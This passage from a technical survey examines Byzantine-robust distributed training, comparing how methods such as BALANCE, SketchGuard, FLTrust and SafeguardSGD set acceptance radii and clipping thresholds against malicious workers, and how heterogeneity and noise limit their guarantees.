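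With ten accepted neighbours, two of them malicious, and α = 0.5, b is 0.1. At θ₀ = 0.3, the attackers can move the worker by at most 3% of its model's norm in the first round. The original BALANCE proof allows for 15% because it also counts the pull of honest neighbours as error.

Rangwala and colleagues remove the honest part by studying the average of all honest models instead of one worker's model. If workers i and j give each other the same weight, their effects on each other cancel in this average. This requires symmetric weights, but BALANCE's radius can differ between workers. Suppose two workers' models have norms 10 and 9 and are 2.8 apart. The first worker's radius is 3 and the second's is 2.7, so only the first accepts the other's model. The theorem therefore counts only honest pairs that accept each other, and assumes that those pairs connect the whole honest network in every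 round.

Let Δ = bθ₀ψ be the largest displacement by malicious models. After many rounds, the average squared gradient norm at the honest average is at most about

3μ²V/(1 − λ²) + 4(MΔ + μΔ²)/η,

where V is of order η²(σ² + ζ²) + Δ². Heterogeneity enters through ζ, here the largest distance between one worker's true gradient and the average. The network enters through λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when information spreads slowly. The factor 1/(1 − λ²) is 1.3 at λ = 0.5 and about 50 at λ = 0.99.

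If workers accept no malicious models, Δ is zero and the second term vanishes, whereas the floor in the BALANCE theorems remains. Otherwise, the bound improves on the trivial bound M² only if Δ is below ηM/4. With b = 0.1 and θ₀ = 0.3, this requires that one training step can move the model by more than 12% of its maximum norm, which is still demanding, though less so than the 60% required in the original analysis.

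Smaller steps make this part of the bound worse, because halving η doubles 4MΔ/η. When a server clips gradients, it multiplies them by η afterwards, so a smaller η reduces both the damage and the honest progress. But a radius based on the model's norm doesn't shrink with η.

The experimental results are consistent with the direction of both new terms. With 50 workers, 20% of them malicious, SketchGuard's test error rose from 0.26 on nearly even data to 0.49 on highly uneven data. Adding links until all workers were directly connected reduced the error from 0.30 to 0.28. Uneven data would raise the error even without attackers, so this is only a loose check of the theorem.

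Most of these experiments used θ₀ = 2, which Rangwala and colleagues call BALANCE's published default, although the BALANCE paper used 0.3. At θ₀ = 2, a worker accepts the negative of its own model in the first round, and with a = 1 it accepts an all-zero model for the first 69% of training. An attacker who stayed inside this radius did severe damage, which a later section describes.

### Screening compressed models

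BALANCE requires a worker to download every neighbour's full model before rejecting any. SketchGuard saves some of this traffic by first comparing short summaries of the models, called sketches. In the main experiments, a sketch had 400 numbers, while a model had about 830,000 to 1.1 million.

To make a sketch, a worker randomly assigns each entry of its model to one of 400 buckets, gives it a random sign and adds up each bucket. All workers use the same buckets and signs, so the distance between two sketches estimates the distance between the models. Suppose two models differ by 3 in one entry and 4 in another, so they are 5 apart. If the two entries fall into different buckets, the sketches are also 5 apart. If they share a bucket, the sketches are 7 or 1 apart, depending on the signs. The average of 7² and 1² is 25, so the squared distance is right on average, but any single estimate can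 be wrong.

In each round, every worker trains locally and then sends its neighbours a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to its model. The network draws the random assignment only after the fingerprints are sent, because many models share each sketch and an attacker who knew the assignment in advance could change a model enormously without changing its sketch. The workers then exchange sketches, apply the BALANCE test to them and download only the models that pass. They check each download against its fingerprint and sketch, permanently ban any sender whose model does not match, and repeat the distance test on the full model before averaging.

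The sketch test is unreliable close to the radius. If a sketch estimates squared distances and squared norms to within a fraction ε, it can give the wrong answer only for models whose true distance lies between

τ√((1 − ε)/(1 + ε)) and τ√((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.15, this ambiguous band runs from 0.86τ to 1.16τ. Larger errors are possible, and the general bound only ensures that each estimate is within 15% about four times in five. In the experiments, the standard deviation of the squared-distance error was about 9%.

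Rangwala and colleagues tested the band by placing malicious models at 1.05τ, just outside the radius. The sketch wrongly accepted them 17.6% of the time. When workers relied on the sketch alone, these mistakes raised the test error from 0.29 to 0.68. When workers also ran the exact test after the download, the error stayed at 0.29 and each mistake only wasted a download. Using the median of five sketches reduced the mistakes to 3.4%, and at 1.2τ a single sketch made no mistakes.

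A sketch can also wrongly exclude an honest model just inside the radius, and the error goes undetected because the worker does not download that model. In the experiments, the sketch and the exact test agreed on every honest neighbour at θ₀ = 2 and on at least 99.88% of them at θ₀ = 1 and 0.5. Agreement could be lower at θ₀ = 0.3, because a tighter threshold brings the radius closer to the honest models.

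Under the standard attacks, SketchGuard's test error stayed within 0.003 of BALANCE's. With 30% of the workers malicious, SketchGuard cut traffic by 30% when BALANCE rejected their models but did not reduce it when BALANCE accepted them.

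## Can a trusted update or earlier rounds supply the scale?

A server can scale the radius using an update it computes on trusted data, what workers sent in earlier rounds, or the distance the model has just moved, which it can calculate exactly. BALANCE instead scales the radius by a model's norm.

### A small trusted data set

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean data set, the root set, and trains on it in every round as a worker would, producing an update u. The server rescales every worker's update to the length of u and then takes a weighted average. Each weight is the cosine of the angle between the worker's update and u, or zero if the cosine is negative.

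Rescaling every update to the same length removes the need to choose a radius, and it lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones. In the experiments, fewer than 100 root examples were enough. On handwritten digits, the test error was 4% even when 60% of the workers were malicious and had tailored their attack to the rule. Plain averaging had the same error without an attack. Rules that compare workers only with one another cannot tolerate a malicious majority.

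The weights work well only if honest updates point in roughly the same direction as u. Suppose eight honest workers have unusual data, so each of their updates has a cosine of 0.2 with u, and two attackers send vectors with a cosine of 0.7. The attackers then hold 1.4/(1.6 + 1.4), or 47%, of the weight. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the root set does not differ too much from the workers' combined data.

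### A multiple of the trusted update's length

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, use a root set to choose an acceptance radius. Their system trains a detector of network attacks across oilfield sites. It accepts an update only if the update's length is at most

τ = θ‖u‖

and its cosine with u is at least −0.3, which allows angles of up to about 107 degrees. The reference point for the length test is zero, and u supplies only the scale.

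To choose θ, they trained for six rounds without attackers and divided the length of each site's update by the length of u. The median ratio was 1.22, the 99th percentile was 1.93 and the maximum was 2.07. They set θ to 3.5. Ten sites and six rounds give only 60 ratios, so the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the two largest.

The wide margin was necessary. With θ = 2.5, which is also above every ratio in the sample, the system rejected 9.2% of honest updates over the full runs, compared with 0.9% at θ = 3.5. The cosine test was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Honest updates must either have grown relative to u after the sixth round or have been longer in the nine other random splits of the data.

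If the server accepts m updates, f Byzantine workers can shift their average by at most fθ‖u‖/m. For three attackers among ten accepted workers, this bound is 1.05‖u‖, enough to cancel an honest average equal to u. The cosine test limits the component of that shift opposite to u to 0.3 × 1.05‖u‖ = 0.315‖u‖. An optional step clips the accepted updates to the length of u.

The table lists these limits alongside results against three attackers who knew the rule and stayed just inside it. The score is macro-F1, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms and is averaged over the 15 traffic classes. Plain averaging scored 0.706 without an attack and 0.046 under this attack.

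| Test | Largest push against u | Largest push in any direction | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1.05‖u‖ | 1.05‖u‖ | 0.039 |
| Length, cosine at least −0.3 | 0.32‖u‖ | 1.05‖u‖ | 0.571 |
| The same, then clip to ‖u‖ | 0.09‖u‖ | 0.30‖u‖ | 0.641 |
| Length, cosine at least 0 | 0 | 1.05‖u‖ | 0.640 |

The length test alone gave no protection here. Requiring a cosine of at least 0 helped about as much as clipping, but it rejected 16.5% of honest updates when there was no attack. Clipping lowered the score by only 0.011 when there were no attackers. A wide acceptance radius can therefore work well with a shorter clipping length.

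The study is small, with one public data set, ten simulated sites and a network with 2,319 parameters. One of the ten data splits used for evaluation was also used to choose θ. MultiKrum scored 0.693 against three attackers, higher than any score in the table, but the attackers had not tailored their attack to it.

The server also has to train on the root set the same way workers train on their own data. If workers take 30 training steps per round and the server takes five, u will be too short whatever the data. Somebody also has to collect the root set and protect it from attackers. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for such a data set among the limitations of earlier methods. Its alternative combines robust aggregation, clipping and two layers of momentum, and it assumes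 smooth losses and noise that rarely takes extreme values.

### Testing updates the server cannot read

An update can reveal what data a worker holds, so workers may want to hide their updates from the server. In PVBRF-ID, each worker splits its update g into two random-looking vectors that add up to g and sends one to each of two servers. Both servers know u, so each can compute the inner product of u with the vector it received. The two results add up to the inner product of u and g, which the cosine test needs.

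The squared length is harder because it involves products between the two parts. A trusted dealer gives the servers shares of a random vector z and of ‖z‖². The servers reveal e = g − z, which also looks random, and use

‖g‖² = ‖e‖² + 2e·z + ‖z‖².

For example, if g and z are single numbers, with g = 5 and z = 12, then e = −7 and the sum is 49 − 168 + 144 = 25, which is g². Each server can compute its share of every term without learning g. A secure comparison then reveals only whether the update passed.

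A limit that the servers know in advance suits this kind of computation, because they only have to compare each update's hidden length with that limit. ARC would require them to rank the hidden lengths against one another.

Aljumaily and colleagues put the communication at about 19 times that of plain averaging. This figure is partly an estimate, because they simulated the secure comparison, the proofs that entries are in range, the dealer, and the clipping of hidden updates as perfect black boxes. If the two servers collude, they can read everything.

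Other systems check hidden updates. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, Prio, RoFL and ELSA check an update's size or format but not its direction relative to trusted data. FLOD compares directions using updates reduced to binary values, and reveals only the weighted aggregate, not a decision about each worker. ShieldFL measures cosines between encrypted gradients.

### The last aggregate

A server without trusted data can use earlier rounds. Centered clipping uses the previous aggregate as its reference point, but that aggregate does not supply a radius.

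The length of an averaged update is also a poor scale for individual updates, because averaging cancels noise. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each of 25 workers adds independent noise of length 3. A single gradient then has length about 3.2, but their average has length about 1.2. If the server used the average's length as its scale, θ would have to be about 2.7 to accept a typical honest worker's update, and the right value would change with the number of workers and the batch size.

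Aljumaily and colleagues replaced u with the previous aggregate, using a cosine limit of 0. Even without attackers, the system rejected 21% of honest updates, compared with 16.5% when it used the root set. With attackers, it failed because they gained control of the previous aggregate.

### Adding up each worker's gradients

History is more useful when the server keeps a separate record for each worker. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some record of this kind is necessary. If an algorithm's output does not depend on which worker sent which gradient, its error on some strongly convex problems with enough workers stays at least of order δσ²/γ. The attackers add a small shift that is indistinguishable from noise in any single round but always points the same way.

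Adding up gradients over rounds exposes a constant shift. Suppose honest noise has length 1 per round and an attacker adds a shift of 0.3 each round. After t rounds, the noise has added up to about √t and the shift to 0.3t. Both are about 3 after 10 rounds, but after 100 rounds the noise is about 10 and the shift is 30. Momentum uses the same effect: with a weight of β = 0.9 on past gradients, it cuts the length of the noise to about a quarter and leaves a constant shift unchanged.

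Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turn this into an acceptance test. The server adds up all the gradients from each worker and picks a central worker, whose sum lies within τ of more than half of the sums. It permanently removes any worker whose sum is further than τ from the central one, where

τ = 4D√(T log(16nT/p)).

D is again the largest possible distance from an honest gradient to the true one, T is the planned number of rounds, and p is the acceptable probability of failure. A second test adds up the inner products of each worker's gradients with the model's displacement from its starting point. Its threshold is τ times the radius of the region the algorithm searches. A third test removes any worker whose gradient in one round is more than 4D from a central gradient.

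For ten workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, τ is about 1,740D, so an attacker that shifts its gradient steadily in one direction can shift it by at most about 0.17D per round. The one-round test alone would allow up to 4D. Over a million rounds, the per-round limit falls to about 0.02D. In the convergence theorem, the attackers' contribution to the final error shrinks in proportion to δ/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the paper proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

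The proof that honest workers always pass has a gap, because it shows only that any two honest sums are within τ of each other, and the central worker may be Byzantine. An honest sum can then be up to 2τ from the central one, so the server could remove an honest worker. Doubling the removal radius fixes this.

The designer must know D, T and the size of the search region in advance, and the guarantee covers only convex losses.

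### Limiting the memory to a window

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to non-convex losses under the name SafeguardSGD. SafeguardSGD adds up gradients over two windows of different lengths and uses thresholds that grow with the square root of the window length. The server accepts workers up to twice the radius it uses to pick the central worker, which avoids the gap in the earlier proof.

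The windows matter because a sum over the whole run lets an attacker concentrate all its permitted deviation in a short attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed this by attacking the 2018 algorithm while training an image classifier for 140 passes through the data. Four of the ten workers behaved honestly except during five consecutive passes, when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Their total deviation was no larger than an honest worker's over the full run, so the algorithm did not remove them. Depending on when the attack began, training diverged or accuracy fell to about 10% within one or two passes.

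The version of SafeguardSGD used in the experiments estimates its threshold from the submitted sums, which it divides by the number of workers still trusted. With ten workers, it finds the sixth-smallest distance from each sum to all ten, including itself. The worker with the smallest such distance, S, becomes the central one, and the server removes workers whose sums are at least 1.5 · max(S, 5) away from it. (The paper also prints this threshold with a minimum in place of the maximum, but the removal rule uses the maximum.)

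Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with four attackers who shifted the average gradient by 0.3 standard deviations. After 100 rounds, honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, which gives a threshold of about 8 to 9.5, and the attackers' sums were at least 12.5 from any honest worker's. The server had removed all four attackers by round 150, and final accuracy was 91.8%. None of the earlier rules in the comparison, including Krum and two kinds of median, exceeded 34%.

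The floor of 5 is an absolute threshold, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose because gradients at the start of training had norms of at most 5. If every gradient were 25 times shorter, the attackers' sums would be about 0.5 away instead of 12.5. This is below the floor, so the server would keep them all.

An attacker can also stay below the threshold. When the four attackers sent the honest gradient multiplied by −0.6, the server removed none of them, and the average shrank to 36% of the honest gradient. Accuracy fell to 89.3% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, it fell from 68% to 60%.

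Karimireddy and colleagues object that both methods assume a strict bound on the noise, which excludes even normally distributed noise. This is only partly right, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are sufficiently rare.

Heterogeneity is a more serious problem. Both methods assume that every honest gradient equals the true gradient on average. An honest hospital with unusual patients would break this assumption, because its gradients would differ from the others in a consistent direction. Its sum would drift away in proportion to t, like an attacker's, so a longer window would make its removal more certain.

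Both methods also need each participant to keep the same identity. An attacker who can leave and rejoin under a new name starts with a clean record each time, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. That would be a real restriction in a network that anyone can join, such as the one that trained the 72-billion-parameter model described earlier.

### Clipping the change in the gradient

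Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, take the scale from the model's last step. In most rounds, workers do not send a gradient. Each sends the change in its gradient between the previous model and the new one, computed on the same examples:

dᵢ = ∇Lᵢ(wₜ₊₁) − ∇Lᵢ(wₜ).

The server clips each change to length at most

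τ = 2μ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖,

combines the clipped changes with a robust rule and adds the result to v, its running estimate of the gradient. It then moves the model by −ηv.

The radius follows from smoothness. If an honest gradient changes at a rate of at most μ as the model moves, then the norm of dᵢ is at most μ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖, so the server never clips an honest change. The factor of 2 leaves some room because workers may compress their messages, which can increase their norm.

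Sending changes in gradients instead of the gradients themselves removes much of the disagreement between workers. Suppose a model has one parameter w and worker i has the loss ½(w − bᵢ)², so its gradient is w − bᵢ. When w moves from 10 to 9, the gradient of a worker with bᵢ = 0 goes from 10 to 9, and that of a worker with bᵢ = 100 goes from −90 to −91. The gradients are 100 apart, but both workers send −1. Here μ is 1 and the radius is 2. Workers whose losses have different curvature send different changes, but no change exceeds the smoothness bound.

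Attackers cannot inflate this radius by sending long vectors in the current round. It also shrinks automatically when the model takes smaller steps.

### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Malinovsky and colleagues designed the method for servers that contact only some of their workers in each round. If a server has 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and picks four at random, the Byzantine workers form a majority in about 3% of rounds. Without clipping, they can move the model arbitrarily far in a single such round.

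Clipping the changes keeps the damage in such a round small. The model moves by η‖v‖, so the clipping radius is 2μη‖v‖. If the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input, v can change by at most 2μη times its length, even when every sampled worker is Byzantine. At μη = 0.05, this limit is 10% of the length of v.

The damage from several bad rounds could still add up, so the server occasionally runs a larger round. It contacts enough workers to keep the Byzantine share within what the robust rule can tolerate, asks them for full gradients, and recomputes v from these without clipping.

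The convergence theorem requires a small step size to allow for bad rounds. In the example with 20 workers, the Byzantine share of the sample exceeds 25% in about a quarter of the smaller rounds. If one round in five is larger, the part of the theorem about bad rounds limits η to about 1/(23μ). Then v can change by at most 9% in each bad round.

Heterogeneity matters again in the full-gradient rounds, because full gradients differ between workers even when the changes in their gradients do not. The theorem still has an error term that grows with δ and ζ² and is larger when full-gradient rounds are rarer. This term vanishes if all workers have the same data.

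The experiments support the result for identical data. As in the example, Malinovsky and colleagues used 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, sampling four at a time, to train a logistic regression. Whenever the attackers had a majority in the sample, they sent a vector pointing from the current model back to the starting one. This kept training stuck at the start unless clipping was used. Training with clipping converged to the exact solution for every multiplier tested, although poorly chosen multipliers slowed it down.

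The method requires a value for μ, which nobody knows for a large neural network. If the estimate is too low, the server clips honest changes and v lags behind the true gradient. If the estimate is too high, a Byzantine majority can do more damage in each round.

For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues propose a simpler version without a proof. Workers send ordinary gradients or momentum vectors, and the server clips their distance from v to θ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖, where θ is tuned. On handwritten digits split unevenly among 20 workers, five of them malicious, robust rules with this clipping did as well as or better than the same rules without it.

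Smoothness no longer justifies the radius in this version. Sampling noise and uneven data would make an ordinary gradient differ from v even if the model had not moved. As the steps become shorter, the radius therefore shrinks towards zero, but the distances from honest gradients to v do not.

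## Does a relative threshold still work as training converges?

A radius proportional to the norm of the true gradient, ‖∇L‖, works well while the gradient is large. As training converges, ‖∇L‖ approaches zero and the radius shrinks with it, but the distances the radius has to cover do not shrink. The radius at the end of the previous section has the same weakness, because it shrinks with the model's steps.

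### How much Byzantine influence a step can absorb

Suppose the server knows ∇L, uses it as the reference point and sets the radius to τ = θ‖∇L‖. No real server knows ∇L, so this is the best case for a relative threshold. Let the accepted Byzantine updates have total weight b in the average R, and assume for now that the honest updates average to exactly ∇L. Each Byzantine update is at most θ‖∇L‖ from ∇L, so

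‖R − ∇L‖ ≤ bθ‖∇L‖.

The part of R that points along ∇L then has length at least (1 − bθ)‖∇L‖. If bθ is below 1, a small enough step against R lowers the loss. For a step size η of at most 1/μ, smoothness gives

L(w − ηR) ≤ L(w) − (η/2)(‖∇L‖² − ‖R − ∇L‖²),

so the loss falls by at least (η/2)(1 − b²θ²)‖∇L‖².

With b = 0.2, θ can be anything below 5. At θ = 2 the guaranteed decrease is 84% of what it would be without attackers, and at θ = 4 it is 36%. If the server measures distance from zero instead of from ∇L, a Byzantine worker can send −θ∇L, and the condition becomes b(1 + θ) < 1, or θ < 4 for the same b.

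The weight b can also change during training. If the server averages only the accepted updates and rejects six of eight honest workers, the combined weight of two attackers rises from b = 0.2 to b = 0.5, and the limit on θ falls from 5 to 2.

### Honest gradients become relatively more distant

The heterogeneity bound from the first section, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, limits the mean squared distance of honest gradients from ∇L to G² + B²‖∇L‖². Dividing by ‖∇L‖² and taking the square root gives a relative distance of at most

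√(B² + G²/‖∇L‖²).

The B part stays constant, but the G part grows without limit as the gradient shrinks.

Take G = 1, B = 0 and θ = 2, and suppose the honest gradients are as far apart as the bound allows. When the true gradient has norm 1, the acceptance radius is 2 and a typical honest gradient is 1 away, inside the radius. When the norm is 0.1, the radius is 0.2 and a typical honest gradient is still 1 away, five times the radius. Accepting it requires θ ≥ 10, but with b = 0.2 the descent condition requires θ < 5. Below a gradient norm of 0.2, no θ meets both requirements.

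Clipping can then stop training even without an attacker. Suppose ten honest workers train a single parameter. Nine of their gradients are always 1/3 below the true gradient and the tenth is 3 above it, so G = 1. The server still measures distance from the true gradient and uses θ = 2.

| True gradient | Radius | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

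With clipping, training stalls at a gradient of 0.25, and a model that starts closer to the solution moves away from it. The plain average would converge exactly. Rejecting the tenth worker and averaging the other nine is worse, because training then stalls at a gradient of 1/3.

A radius based on the submitted gradients avoids this failure because individual honest gradients stay long, but the radius can then be too large. If the true gradient has norm 0.1 and G = 1, honest gradients typically have norms of about 1, so twice the median norm gives a radius of about 2. Two attackers among ten workers can then shift the average by 0.4, four times the length of the true gradient.

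A relative threshold can keep working until training converges if G = 0. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a regression example with two honest workers whose gradients at w are w and 0. The average is w/2 and each gradient is |w|/2 away from it, so the relative distance is 1 throughout training, and a radius with θ = 1 never excludes either worker. But G² is at least the mean squared length of the honest gradients at the best shared model, so G is zero only if that model is also a stationary point of every honest worker's own loss. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit everyone's data.

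Some older guarantees assume that the relative distance stays bounded. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) gives a sufficient condition that requires the standard deviation of the gradients to stay below a fixed multiple of the true gradient's norm. That norm goes to zero at the solution, so if the gradients still vary there, training must violate the condition before reaching it.

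### What robust gradient descent guarantees

An (f, κ)-robust rule has a squared error of at most κ(G² + B²‖∇L‖²). *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* splits this bound into a relative part, κB²‖∇L‖², and an absolute part, κG². The relative part shrinks with the gradient and does not by itself prevent convergence if κB² < 1, but the absolute part does not shrink.

Substituting this error into the descent inequality shows that the loss falls whenever

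‖∇L‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

Summing the inequality over T rounds with η = 1/μ gives the convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues, which adds a term for the starting model to the bound given earlier. The average of ‖∇L‖² over the run is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2μ · (initial gap)/((1 − κB²)T),

where the initial gap is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. The added term vanishes with more rounds. Heterogeneity can also slow training down. For strongly convex losses, κB² = 0.5 doubles the number of rounds in the bound, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown is avoidable.

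A robust rule's error is at most √κ times the honest spread, so the step lowers the loss as long as the honest relative distance is below 1/√κ. The table gives this limit for one Byzantine worker in ten. It uses bounds from *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, from Bareilles and colleagues for Krum and MultiKrum, and from Allouah and colleagues for nearest-neighbour averaging.

| Rule | κ, at most | Guaranteed descent below a relative distance of |
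|---|---|---|
| Smallest κ any rule can have | 0.125 | 2.8 |
| Centered clipping, radius reset every pass | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| Krum after nearest-neighbour averaging | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| MultiKrum, averaging nine vectors | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 0.39 |

Most of these rules lose their guarantee while the distance between honest gradients and the true gradient is still smaller than the true gradient's norm. These guarantees are worst-case bounds, and training often continues to improve well after they stop applying.

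### The lower bound for every algorithm

A cleverer threshold cannot remove the error floor. Below the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), the lower bound from the first section still applies to every algorithm in the worst case:

‖∇L‖² ≥ ¼ · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

Allouah and colleagues prove it with two situations that look identical to the server. A small version with B = 0 has ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and one parameter. Two workers report gradients of the loss ½(w − z)², whose minimum is at z, and the other eight report gradients of ½w², whose minimum is at 0.

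If the two workers at z are honest, the attackers are among the other eight, and the honest average has its minimum at z/4. If the two are Byzantine, the honest minimum is at 0. The best compromise is w = z/8, where the squared gradient is z²/64 in both cases. In the first case the honest gradients have variance 3z²/16. Setting this equal to G² gives an error of G²/12, which matches the formula.

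The radius should not exclude the two workers in the first case or accept them unchanged in the second. Re-estimating θ every round does not help, because the server receives the same messages in both cases.

For B > 0, the proof gives the n − 2f workers in the middle flatter losses, so they pull less strongly towards their own minimum. B limits how much flatter these losses can be. At or beyond the breakdown point, B allows them to be flat enough that the two possible solutions can be arbitrarily far apart.

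The table gives the lower bound as a gradient norm, in multiples of G.

| Byzantine fraction | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.71 | no guarantee possible |

A rule with the smallest possible κ would guarantee a norm of at most twice these values, so there is little room for improvement in the worst case.

The breakdown point has some experimental support. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, all with nearest-neighbour averaging, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2. This doesn't prove that every rule would fail, but it fits this theory better than the older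 limit of one half.

### A good starting model

Close to the breakdown point, the lower bound can exceed the error of an untrained model. With B = 1 and 1,000 Byzantine workers among 3,001, the bound is 250G². If every honest gradient at the starting model is shorter than 5G, the squared norm of their average is below 25G² before any training, which is less than the bound. This is possible because, as noted earlier, the lower bound allows arbitrarily long starting gradients.

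ARC benefits from a good starting point because its error bound depends on the length of the initial honest gradients. The benefit comes from keeping the model out of regions with long gradients, which helps little in the last stage of training. When the true gradient norm is 0.1 and G = 1, ARC's radius is typically about 1, ten times that norm.

### Sampling noise and larger batches

Sampling noise has the same effect as G. If a worker's gradient has noise σ, its relative distance is at most √(B² + (G² + σ²)/‖∇L‖²).

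*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured gradient noise in more than 400 training runs. The gradient noise scale is the variance of a single example's gradient divided by ‖∇L‖². Dividing it by the batch size and taking the square root gives the relative distance due to noise. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for language models, tens of thousands of images for classifiers and hundreds of images for image generators.

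If the noise scale is a million tokens and a worker computes its gradient on 32,768 tokens, the distance between that gradient and the true gradient is typically 5.5 times the true gradient's norm. For an image classifier with a noise scale of 10,000 and a batch of 32, the distance is about 18 times the norm. In both cases, a threshold of θ = 2 around the true gradient would exclude almost every honest worker, even if all workers had the same data.

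The noise scale generally grows as the loss falls, according to *LIBRA* (2026), so a batch that is large enough early in training may be too small later. If the per-example noise stays constant while the gradient becomes ten times shorter, the batch must be a hundred times larger to keep the same relative distance. Developers of large language models already increase batch sizes during training for efficiency. DeepSeek-V3's batch size, for example, increased from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences, which cuts the noise in the batch gradient by a factor of about 2.2.

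With a fixed amount of computation, larger batches allow fewer steps. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the batch size with the best convergence bound grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight workers and a fixed number of passes through the data. The attackers shifted their updates slightly, staying within the spread of the honest workers' updates. The table gives final accuracy with centered clipping, in per cent.

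| Batch per worker | No attackers | One attacker | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 72.8 |
| 128 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 84.9 |
| 512 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 87.5 |

The best batch size in the full experiment was 32 with no attackers, 128 with one and 512 with three. Yang and colleagues divided the data randomly, which favours large batches. Large batches would not reduce the heterogeneity that a non-random split could introduce.

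### Momentum

Momentum also reduces noise but not heterogeneity, and it does not require a larger batch. Each worker sends

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ,

a running average of its own gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its length falls by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), to 23% at β = 0.9 and 7% at β = 0.99.

Suppose the true gradient has norm 0.1, with G = 1, B = 0 and noise of 4 per gradient. The relative distance is 41 without momentum, 13.6 at β = 0.9 and 10.4 at β = 0.99. More averaging by the workers cannot bring it below 10, which is G divided by the norm of the true gradient.

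The running average also lags behind the model because it includes gradients from earlier rounds. Yang and colleagues bound this lag by a multiple of μη/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a step size one tenth as large to keep the same bound.

If all workers draw from the same data, momentum can remove the floor entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable robust rule and with η and 1 − β both falling as the planned number of rounds T grows, the average squared gradient norm shrinks roughly in proportion to

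σ√((1/n + δ)/T).

The clipping radius should shrink as noise falls, but the right amount depends on how much of the spread comes from noise and how much from heterogeneity. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply the radius by 1 − β when workers send running averages. At β = 0.9, this cuts the radius to 10% of its original value, but averaging reduces independent noise only to 23% and doesn't reduce heterogeneity at all. A radius that suited the raw gradients would therefore be too small after this adjustment.

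### Normalised steps

A server can also limit the length of the model's step after combining the updates. If v is the robust aggregate of the workers' momentum vectors, a normalised step is

w ← w − ηv/‖v‖.

The model then moves exactly η per round, however long v is. Yang and colleagues proposed this for workers with identical data, mainly to recover the accuracy lost with large batches. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to workers with different data and to a wider class of losses.

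Under ordinary smoothness, a single constant μ limits how fast the gradient can change. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness lets this limit grow with the gradient norm, as L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖ for constants L₀ and L₁. The loss ‖w‖⁴ satisfies only this second, weaker condition, because its curvature grows without limit as w moves away from zero. A step proportional to the gradient can overshoot badly in a steep region, while a normalised step is never longer than η.

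The proof by Bolatov and colleagues rests on the inequality

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η‖∇L‖ + 2η‖v − ∇L‖ + terms of order η².

For small η, the inequality guarantees descent if the error in the aggregate v is less than half the length of the true gradient ∇L. The factor of 2 makes this condition stricter than necessary, because any error shorter than ∇L leaves v within 90 degrees of ∇L. With b = 0.2 and θ = 2, the relative error is at most 0.4, so the angle is at most 24 degrees. The step then makes at least 92% of the ideal progress, while the inequality guarantees only 20%.

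Normalising the average gradient can increase the harm from an attack near the solution. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1, and two attackers among ten workers send −2. The average is −0.32, so an ordinary step moves the model 0.32η in the wrong direction, while a normalised step moves it η.

Steps of fixed length also overshoot the solution, so η has to be smaller in longer runs. In the theorem, η is proportional to K^(−3/4) for a run of K rounds, and 1 − β is about K^(−1/2). The smallest expected gradient norm during the run is then at most

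(a term of order K^(−1/4)) + 4cζ,

where ζ is the heterogeneity and c limits the aggregate's error to c times the mean honest distance from the honest average. All the noise terms vanish as K grows, but halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The heterogeneity term remains.

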